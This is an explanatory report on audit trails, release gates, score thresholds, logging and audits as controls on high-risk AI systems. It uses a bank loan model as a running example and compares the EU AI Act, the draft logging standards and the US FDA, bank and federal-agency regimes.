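# Audit trails, release gates and threshold monitoring as controls on high-risk AI systems

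## What audit trails, release gates, scores and thresholds do

Audit trails, release gates, scores and thresholds are controls on high-risk AI systems, meaning systems that a law or policy puts under stricter duties because their errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. Software that screens job applicants, reads medical scans or decides on loans is typical. Some duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it.

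A log is the automatic, time-stamped record of events in a system. An audit trail consists of the logs, documents and sign-offs that let an outsider reconstruct what a system did and who decided what. A release gate is a point at which a system may not go into use, or change, until it meets stated conditions and someone signs off. A score is a number that sums up a system's risk or performance and is used in a decision. A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, that triggers a stated action when it is crossed. Threshold monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system in use against such values.

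Together the controls form a loop. Developers test a system and score it. If the scores meet the gate's conditions, a named person signs and the system goes into use. Logs record what it does, and staff or software compare measurements from the logs with the thresholds. Crossing a threshold triggers an action such as a review, a return to an older version or a shutdown. A changed system has to pass the gate again. From time to time an auditor checks that these steps were followed.

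The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines "control" in the engineering sense, as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ. By that definition, a log is only the part of a control that supplies the measurements. The standard was still a final draft in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

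### A loan model in the loop

Suppose a bank uses a model to score applicants for personal loans. The score is the estimated probability that an applicant will fall three months behind on payments within a year, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 8%. On 3 March a woman applies and scores 11%, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The bank's system logs the following.

| Log entry | This refusal | What an outsider can check |
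|---|---|---|
| Time and application number | 3 March, 10:42, no. 20817 | Which policy was in force |
| Model version | 4.2 | Whether that version had passed the gate |
| Inputs as the model received them | Income, debts, two missed payments | Whether the data were right |
| Score and cut-off | 11%, against 8% | Whether the bank kept to its own limit |
| Reasons sent to the applicant | High debt for her income, missed payments | Whether the reasons match the inputs |
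| Human decision | Officer upheld the refusal after 40 seconds | Whether anyone really looked |

US law requires part of this record. Under Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rules, a lender that rejects an application must notify the applicant and give specific reasons. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires the lender to keep, for 25 months after the notice, the application, any other recorded information it used in the evaluation, the notice and the reasons. A lender that decides mechanically, using only items typed into a computer, may keep just those items. The rule does not mention the model's version or the cut-off, so a lender could comply with it and still keep a file that does not contain enough information to rerun the decision.

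In May the developers want to replace version 4.2 with version 4.3, and the bank's release gate has four conditions. On last year's loans, which the developers kept out of the training data, the new version must separate good borrowers from bad ones at least as well as the old version. Its predicted default rate for those loans must be within half a percentage point of the actual rate. The impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by the highest group's approval rate, must be at least 0.80. Finally, the head of model validation, who does not report to the developers, must sign off. In the tests, version 4.3 approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, so the gate blocks the release until the developers change the model and rerun every test.

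A real US bank would have much freedom in setting such a gate. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers statistical scoring models but not generative AI, generally calls for validation before a model's first use. It allows exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in those cases. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. But the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may do so for unsafe practices or breaches of law. The fairness condition is also the bank's own choice, at least under the federal credit rule. The CFPB has dropped liability for unintended unequal effects from that rule, while signalling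 that lenders may still monitor outcomes by group, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul*.

The corrected version goes live in July. The developers expect 4% of the borrowers it accepts to fall behind on repayments. If the figure reaches 5%, the validation team must review the model within ten working days. At 6%, the bank withdraws the model and goes back to version 4.2. Chance alone will sometimes push a monthly figure over a limit, so choosing the limits is partly a statistical problem. Defaults also take months to appear, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank therefore also watches for drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make the system less accurate. If applicants' average debt leaves the range that the developers tested,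 the validation team has a reason to check the model before defaults appear.

In October the figure reaches 5.2%. At the end of the year an auditor finds in the records that it crossed the threshold and asks for the review that should have followed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, a 2025 proposal, includes this kind of check, in which the auditor verifies that incidents led to responses such as model updates or revised policies.

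### What the controls add to a human overseer

Many rules for high-risk systems also require human oversight. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes this to include monitoring a system in operation and intervening in it. At the bank, this is the loan officer's job, but there is good reason not to rely on her alone, because people tend to lean on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

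A score's errors can also carry over into the human decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. Their decisions were no more accurate with the score, and in some conditions the racial disparity in them grew. People's confidence is also a poor guide to how well they are checking a system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI system that wrote code. They felt sure of their work while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Both results come from controlled settings, and the second sample is small, but they fit an older explanation that *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) takes from the psychologist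 Lisanne Bainbridge, that automation leaves people with the monitoring, which is the work they do worst.

The other controls make up for the officer's limits. She sees one file at a time, so she can't see the difference between 60% and 45%. The release gate shows that difference to someone who has time to study it and can refuse the release before any applicant is affected. During use, threshold monitoring warns of changes she can't see from her desk, such as a rise in defaults from 4% to 5.2%. The log lets a colleague, a regulator or a court later reopen a refusal that she confirmed in 40 seconds.

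None of these controls works alone. A log, for example, prevents nothing if nobody reads it. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Traccia* that recording what a system does neither enforces a policy nor stops bad behaviour, although most of them work for a company that builds a governance product on logs. ISO/IEC likewise say in their draft that the value of logs depends on whether an organisation has processes or tools for acting on them. They add that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

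A release gate with a numerical pass mark can look stricter than it is. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes gates with pass marks of 70, 75 and 80 out of 100, together with an automatic freeze on releases. One of the conditions is that risk forecasts have a Brier score of 0.25 or lower. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who answers "50%" to every question always scores 0.5² = 0.25, and so meets the condition without knowing anything about the risks.

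Thresholds have a similar weakness, because they cover only what someone chose to measure. If the bank tracks approval rates only by sex, a gap between neighbourhoods can widen without setting off an alarm. When an alarm does go off, someone needs the authority to withdraw the model, even if it is making money.

### Thresholds that bind and thresholds that inform

Once the figure crosses the bank's 6% limit, the bank must stop using the model, whatever its managers think. At the 5% limit, the validation team must review the model but may decide to change nothing. The Federal Reserve guidance also leaves the decision open, since under it a persistent deviation beyond a bank's own performance thresholds "may" warrant adjusting or rebuilding the model.

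*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) sketches how a binding threshold could work in software. If the difference in outcomes for a language group exceeds its limit, the pipeline blocks the release and opens a repair ticket containing the offending data. A reviewer may approve the release only after the system has gone through the gate again and passed. The paper gives no data on how this design performs.

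The main argument for binding limits set in advance is that they prevent a company from deciding after the fact that a measured risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company with a powerful model ready for release has strong reasons to do this. A limit set beforehand also ties the measurement to a decision. But a company that cannot change the limit can still produce a lower risk estimate, so the pressure shifts to the measurement. Estimates of the risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are also highly unreliable. The paper therefore recommends that limits on estimated risk inform release decisions but not settle them. It recommends basing those decisions mainly on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards, because abilities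 are easier to test than risks.

The bank is in a better position. It can count missed payments, so a binding limit on them rests on something solid.

Organisations can also set more than one limit. In the UK nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

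### Internal and external audits

An audit is a systematic, independent and documented check of evidence against stated criteria. It should end in a verdict on whether the system passed, so that readers can act on the result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) uses this requirement to distinguish an audit from a risk assessment, which can end in an open list of concerns.

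ISO/IEC call an audit internal if the organisation conducts it or commissions it on its own behalf, and external if a customer, an independent auditing body or a government agency does so. Other writers classify hired firms differently, which causes confusion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an independent firm under contract to the audited company an external auditor, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company did not hire. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, classify any auditor under contract to the audited company as internal.

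Internal auditors have more access than outsiders but less independence. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) points out that they can see code, data and minutes, while outsiders can often only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. At the bank, the internal auditor could establish in an afternoon that nobody carried out the October review. An outsider without access to the records might never learn that the threshold had been crossed. But internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they examine, a risk that *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises about US government agencies, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal auditors' findings as credible.

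*Outsider Oversight* (2022) warns that an outside audit may be no different in practice from an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and faces few consequences afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors with deep access to confidential information. It cites tests by government institutes in the UK and the US that found safety problems in AI models, which the developers fixed before release. It also notes that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often.

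Audits do not reliably lead to change. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, along with audit work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some of the audits led to results such as a redesign, a recall or a new rule.

### Kinds of evidence

Laws, standards and company frameworks set out what organisations must do or have promised to do. Statistical theory shows the limits of what a score or an alarm can detect. Simulations and experiments test monitoring and review under known conditions, while field studies and surveys, many of them from hospitals, record how people use these tools at work. New York City's mandatory audit law has been in force long enough for researchers to study compliance, and inspections and incident reports examine single organisations in detail. For each kind of evidence, the main question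 is whether the control changes what happens or only what people write down.

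## How laws specify release gates and monitoring

Legal texts set out what organisations must do but are poor evidence of whether they do it. The EU's AI Act of 2024, a detailed law that covers many sectors, has hardly any compliance to study yet, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its text still establishes who chooses a threshold, who signs off a release and what must happen after a breach. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the wording as it has stood since July 2026.

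### Which systems count as high-risk

A provider first has to decide whether its system is high-risk. Under Article 6, AI in a regulated product such as a lift, toy or medical device is high-risk if the product already needs an assessment by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Other AI is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Under the 2026 amendments, AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

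A use listed in Annex III is not classified as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating them using personal data. A model that scores loan applicants does this, so it is always high-risk, but the list excludes tools for detecting financial fraud.

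The provider itself decides whether its system is high-risk. If it concludes that the system is not, it must document its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can then ask to see the reasons. Until they do, nobody outside the company has checked the decision, which determines whether the other duties apply. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. It published a draft in May and took comments until 23 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

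### Testing against thresholds set in advance

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It estimates these risks, takes measures against them and revises the analysis as data come in from use. It must then judge the remaining risk acceptable, though the Act provides no scale for that judgement.

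The provider must also test the system before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", and the choice of definition matters a great deal.

Article 9 does not settle how much evidence a provider needs that its tool meets a threshold. Suppose a provider sets a limit of 10% wrongful rejections and tests its tool on 50 qualified applicants, of whom the tool rejects five. The tool passes if the limit applies to the measured rate, but a tool that wrongly rejects 15% of qualified people in the long run could easily produce the same result. A stricter provider might require 95% confidence that the long-run rate is below 10%, in which case its tool could wrongly reject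 at most one of the 50. Both providers fixed their thresholds in advance, and both could advertise a 10% limit.

Article 15 similarly requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare, along with the metrics, in the instructions for use. The Commission's task is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. The Act therefore requires thresholds but lets each provider set the values its own system must meet.

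There are good reasons for the law not to set the threshold's value. The same article governs exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery, and no single error rate makes sense for both. Even within one field, the right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on what happens next. A tool that flags scans for a second look can tolerate more false alarms than one that sends patients to surgery. A number in a statute would also be hard to change as systems improve, and providers would have little reason to do better than the legal minimum. Even without a legal value, the duty to set the threshold beforehand has some effect, because it leaves a record. Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation, requires the metrics used and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. An authority can compare those reports with what the provider released.

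The argument against letting providers set their own thresholds is that they have an interest in passing. A company usually knows from development roughly how well its system performs, so it can pick a threshold just below that level and still have set it before the formal test. Two competing hiring tools could meet very different thresholds and carry the same mark of conformity. The Act requires thresholds to be "appropriate", which lets an authority object to a lax one. But the authority has to examine the threshold first, and for most of the uses in Annex III no outside body has to do so before the system goes on sale. Leaving thresholds to the provider seems defensible where an independent body reviews them, but much less so where the same company classifies the system, sets the threshold, runs the test and certifies the result.

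### Quality management and EN 18286

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures with thirteen parts. These include which tests to run before, during and after development and how often to run them, data handling, management of later changes, monitoring after release and incident reporting. One part is an accountability framework that assigns responsibilities to managers and staff. The Act does not name a job title that must approve a release, so a provider would use this framework to decide who does. The bank in the earlier example gave that power to a head of validation outside the development team, but Article 17 would also allow the bank to give it to the head of development.

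Under Article 17, a bank fulfils most of its quality management duty by complying with EU rules on internal governance in financial services. It must still set up risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting under the Act. Smaller companies may scale down their procedures, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Companies that scale down must still keep the rigour needed for their systems to comply.

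*EN 18286* (2026), a standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), now fills in some of the detail on quality management for providers under the Act. The October 2025 draft has clauses on validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after release, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. The formal vote closed in June 2026. According to the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to the standard. The portal's article, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), calls it the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI.

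Publication matters because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The Act is slightly inconsistent about how this applies to EN 18286, the quality management standard. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the technical requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, while the quality management duty is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that the legislators meant to include quality management.

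The standard is unlikely to settle what a good threshold is. It can require a provider to have a procedure for choosing and checking limits, but it applies to every sector, so it is poorly suited to setting the limits themselves. Those would have to come from accuracy standards, sector-specific rules or authorities' decisions in individual cases.

### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The Act's release gate is conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The provider then draws up an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking.

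Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider carries out the assessment alone, for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, education and credit. Only biometric systems may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. A biometrics provider can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission has adopted. If neither exists, or the provider has applied the standards only in part, it must use a notified body. Applying a quality management standard alone does not qualify a provider for internal control, because the assessment also covers data, accuracy, human oversight and the other technical requirements.

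AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. If a medical device needs assessment by a notified body, that assessment also covers its AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding a high-risk AI component does not in itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

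A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products and up to four years for Annex III systems. The body must reassess the system before extending the certificate, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements. The internal control procedure includes no such outside check. The Commission may require notified bodies to assess more of the Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked in practice and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

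Authorities can examine a self-assessed system later. They can obtain the provider's documentation and its training and test data, as well as the source code if they need it to judge conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. These powers compensate for the lack of an outside assessment only to the extent that authorities have the staff to use them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, in summer 2026 only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified the Commission of the national contact point that the Act requires, while notifications from Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting final national decisions.

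### When a change reopens the gate

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a bank's original documentation provides for yearly retraining on new loans within stated limits, a retrained version that stays within them can go live without a new assessment. If the bank starts using the loan model to screen tenants, the model needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act explicitly says that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial.

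This rewards providers for planning ahead. It also gives them a reason to describe planned changes broadly, and under internal control no outsider reviews that description before release.

A deployer that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Without that help, a hospital that adapted a diagnostic system would have to certify a system it could not fully inspect.

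Article 111 exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the new duties begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains in its recitals that the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without certification under the Act. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if an update would make the system more accurate. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities are meant to use.

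### Monitoring, correction and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system after release, for as long as it is in use. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data, from deployers or other sources, to check whether the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets out its method in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The automatic logs that Article 12 requires are one source of data.

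Article 72 does not mention thresholds. The provider must test against limits before release, but it does not have to set an accuracy level below which the system is reviewed, and the article sets no frequency for measurements. A provider could plan a yearly report on customer complaints, and an authority that found this inadequate would have to rely on general words such as "actively and systematically". The Act allows, but does not require, providers to keep applying their test thresholds once a system is in use. For example, the provider of the hiring tool with a limit of 10% could review it whenever the measured rate exceeded that figure.

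The original Act would have narrowed the gap by requiring the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by February 2026. The amending law replaces this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. In the recitals, the European Union describes the template as voluntary and argues that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan, as the law firm Steptoe points out. But without common elements, authorities will find it harder to compare plans or spot what a provider has left out. The guidance is also due only three months before the first group of providers needs it.

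Deployers also have monitoring duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks again satisfy the routine monitoring duty by following financial governance rules.

Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately if it "considers or has reason to consider" that the system breaches the Act. Because the duty also covers a provider that only "has reason to consider" this, a provider cannot escape it by ignoring its own data. Still, a crossed limit in the monitoring plan would be much clearer evidence of such a reason than a gradual decline for which nobody had set a limit.

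Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

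These rules catch some failures much better than others. A rise in loan defaults from 4% to 5.2% is not a serious incident, but a model unlawfully turning down women probably would be, because it would breach fundamental rights law. Someone has to compare outcomes by sex to find that breach, so incident reporting depends on what the monitoring plan measures.

### When the duties apply

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. In the law's recitals, the European Union attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities.

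| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act applies in general, apart from the parts that Article 113 lists |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission must specify where product law already gives equal protection and can replace some AI Act duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Guidance on monitoring plans is due |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification rules, technical requirements and provider and deployer duties start for Annex III uses |
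| 2 August 2028 | The same rules start for AI in regulated products |

Published summaries differ on when Articles 72 and 73 apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of regulation, states that monitoring and incident reporting began to apply on 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives two later dates for incident reporting, December 2027 and August 2028.

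The wording of Article 113 supports the earlier date. The Act applies from 2 August 2026 except where Article 113 provides otherwise, and for high-risk systems that article postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't cover them. For AI in products, the amendment brought the two articles forward. The old text delayed the product rule in Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new text omits that phrase.

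In practice, though, the two articles apply to almost nothing yet. They bind providers of high-risk systems, but Article 6, which defines high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check are both in postponed sections. Article 111 also exempts systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launched a hiring tool in October 2026 therefore has no evident duty to report incidents with it now.

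The most plausible reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026 but will not require providers to act until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products. This reading is open to dispute because Article 111 refers to "the date of application of Chapter III", and different sections of that chapter have different dates. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the date for incident reporting, but it predates the amendment and does not resolve the question. The final guidance had still not been issued in summer 2026.

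### Three American designs

The United States mostly regulates high-risk AI through the agencies responsible for each field, although some states and cities have laws on subjects such as frontier AI developers and hiring tools. Three federal approaches are useful comparisons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves change control plans for medical devices. Bank regulators issue guidance on model risk, and in 2026 they replaced the 2011 text, SR 11-7, with a revised version. The White House Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies' own use of "high-impact" AI.

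| Design | Who sets the limit | Who signs | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA reviews it | The FDA authorises the plan, and the manufacturer approves each update | The manufacturer may not release the update under the plan |
| Bank model risk guidance | The bank | The bank's own management | The bank decides, under general supervision |
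| M-25-21 | The agency | An agency official accepts the risk | The agency must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver |
| EU AI Act, internal control | The provider | The provider | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act |

A significant change to a medical device normally needs a new submission to the FDA, which is slow for software that is improved by retraining several times a year. A 2022 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act addressed this by letting manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks.

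The manufacturer of software that marks possible tumours on lung scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new types of scanner. The plan might promise to release a version only if it finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test cases and raises no more false alarms than before. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release a version that passes to hospitals without another submission. It cannot use the plan to release a version that fails, or to make a change the plan does not cover, such as reading liver scans. It is illegal to release a change without a new submission if one is required.

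The AI Act's rule on changes that the provider planned in advance works in much the same way. The main difference is that the FDA reviews the acceptance criteria before the device reaches patients, whereas a provider of credit or hiring software in the EU approves its own. FDA review also has limits, because the agency judges the criteria once, on the evidence available at the time, and a fixed test set can become unrepresentative as patients and equipment change.

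The bank guidance, which supervisors cannot enforce, gives the organisation the most freedom. But supervisors examine banks regularly, so they may well see how a bank has used that freedom. No outsider routinely examines a company that certifies its own hiring tool under the AI Act.

M-25-21 has the firmest consequence on paper, because it requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not follow its required practices. High-impact AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for government decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use and write an impact assessment, which includes an independent review inside the agency. It must then monitor the system for problems such as drift, train the people who operate it and offer those affected a way to appeal. The memorandum gave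 agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place.

The memorandum contains no numerical limits, so each agency decides how accurate a system must be. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase overall risks or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, and the agency must publish a summary. However, the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system.

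## What a high-risk AI system has to log

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (a change that calls for a new conformity assessment). They must also support the provider's monitoring after release and let the deployer monitor the system's operation.

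The article requires a high-risk system to be able to keep logs, with a level of traceability that suits its purpose, but it specifies little about what the logs must contain. It does not list what a loan model or a hiring tool must record. The provider decides that, as it does with test thresholds.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people in a street with a police watchlist. For these systems the AI Act sets a minimum of four items:

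- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border uses. After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use the log to find the image, the watchlist and the people who checked the match. The required minimum does not include the similarity score, the cut-off or what the checkers concluded. It also leaves out faces that produced no match, which protects passers-by but means nobody can use the log to count the wanted people the system missed.

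### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

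Control of the logs often depends on where the software runs. A hospital that runs diagnostic software on its own servers may hold all the logs, while the provider holds none. If a provider hosts a hiring tool, the provider has the scores, but the employer's system may have the only record of what the recruiter did with them. An investigator needs both records, and neither article requires either party to keep a copy of the other's. Authorities can request logs from a provider under Article 21, but again only those the provider controls.

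Six months is too short for some systems. The loan model predicts defaults over a year, so a lender that deleted each entry after six months could never use the log to compare a score with the full year's outcome. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose should prevent this, but someone has to enforce it. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after release. Three years after a launch, an authority might therefore find a complete file on how the provider tested a system but no record of how it treated people.

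CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard, would extend the log retention period where a foreseeable hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. The provider would have to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For software that reads lung scans, that could mean years, because a missed tumour may take that long to come to light.

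### Two draft standards

The CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the draft international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. The international text describes how any AI system can log events, and the European one connects logging to the AI Act. Smith traces this division to a 1991 agreement between ISO and CEN to avoid developing the same standard twice. The European draft lists the international text as a normative reference, so a provider that follows the European standard will also have to meet at least part of the international one.

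Neither text gives providers a presumption of conformity yet. An undated project page from DIN, the German standards body, lists the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that it has been published or soon will be. The page still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN opened prEN 18229-1 for comments on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027, about six months before the logging duty starts for the uses in Annex III. That leaves providers little time to rebuild a logging system around the final text.

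ISO/IEC's November 2025 draft sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups. The last column below shows how they apply to the bank's loan model.

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | An applicant enters a monthly income of zero |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's domain, drift | Average debt leaves the tested range |
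| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | The loan officer overrules a refusal |

A provider does not have to log every such event. Under the ISO/IEC standard, the provider uses risk to decide which events to detect and which of those to log, and it must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also recommend how often to monitor the relevant events. The standard sets no universal list of events to log, but an auditor can check the logs against the provider's written criteria.

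VDE, a German electrotechnical association that sells compliance advice, summarises the draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), a useful guide to the information in each log entry. The summary lists error codes, messages and severity, then the steps that followed a failure, such as retries, fallbacks, user warnings and recovery. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. VDE presents all of this as mandatory, but the draft separates required from recommended information. For example, its clause on traceability states that entries "should" carry a timestamp, and standards use "should" for recommendations.

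These fields suit software that malfunctions. A loan model can work exactly as its developers intended and still turn down too many women, without producing an error code. The trigger for unwanted bias is meant for such cases.

VDE report that the draft does not require organisations to keep all logs indefinitely. Logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes require durable storage and secure backups. Rules determine who may read, write or delete entries. Third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and deletion once they no longer need the data. An audit firm can meet those conditions, but a rejected applicant or a journalist probably can't.

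CEN's draft starts from harm. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. If the loan model treats part-time work as a sign of likely default, that is a hazard, and the hazardous situation arises when part-time workers, many of them women, apply. The harm is discrimination, which counts under the draft even if the women never learn of it. The provider therefore needs to record working hours and the outcome of each application.

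Three other purposes lead to further entries. To detect a possible substantial modification, the bank might log any use of the model on tenants instead of borrowers. To support monitoring after release, it would record repayments so that the provider could compare them with the scores. To help the deployer monitor daily operation, it might log how often officers overrule the model. The draft gives each purpose its own clause, which makes it harder for a provider to log only crashes.

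CEN also defines traceability under Article 12 more exactly. An authority or the provider must be able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could pass this test without containing enough to show whether the bank was right to refuse a particular applicant.

Like the Act itself, both drafts are specifications, so they are no evidence that any company keeps such logs or that anyone reads them.

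### A sample entry for the loan model

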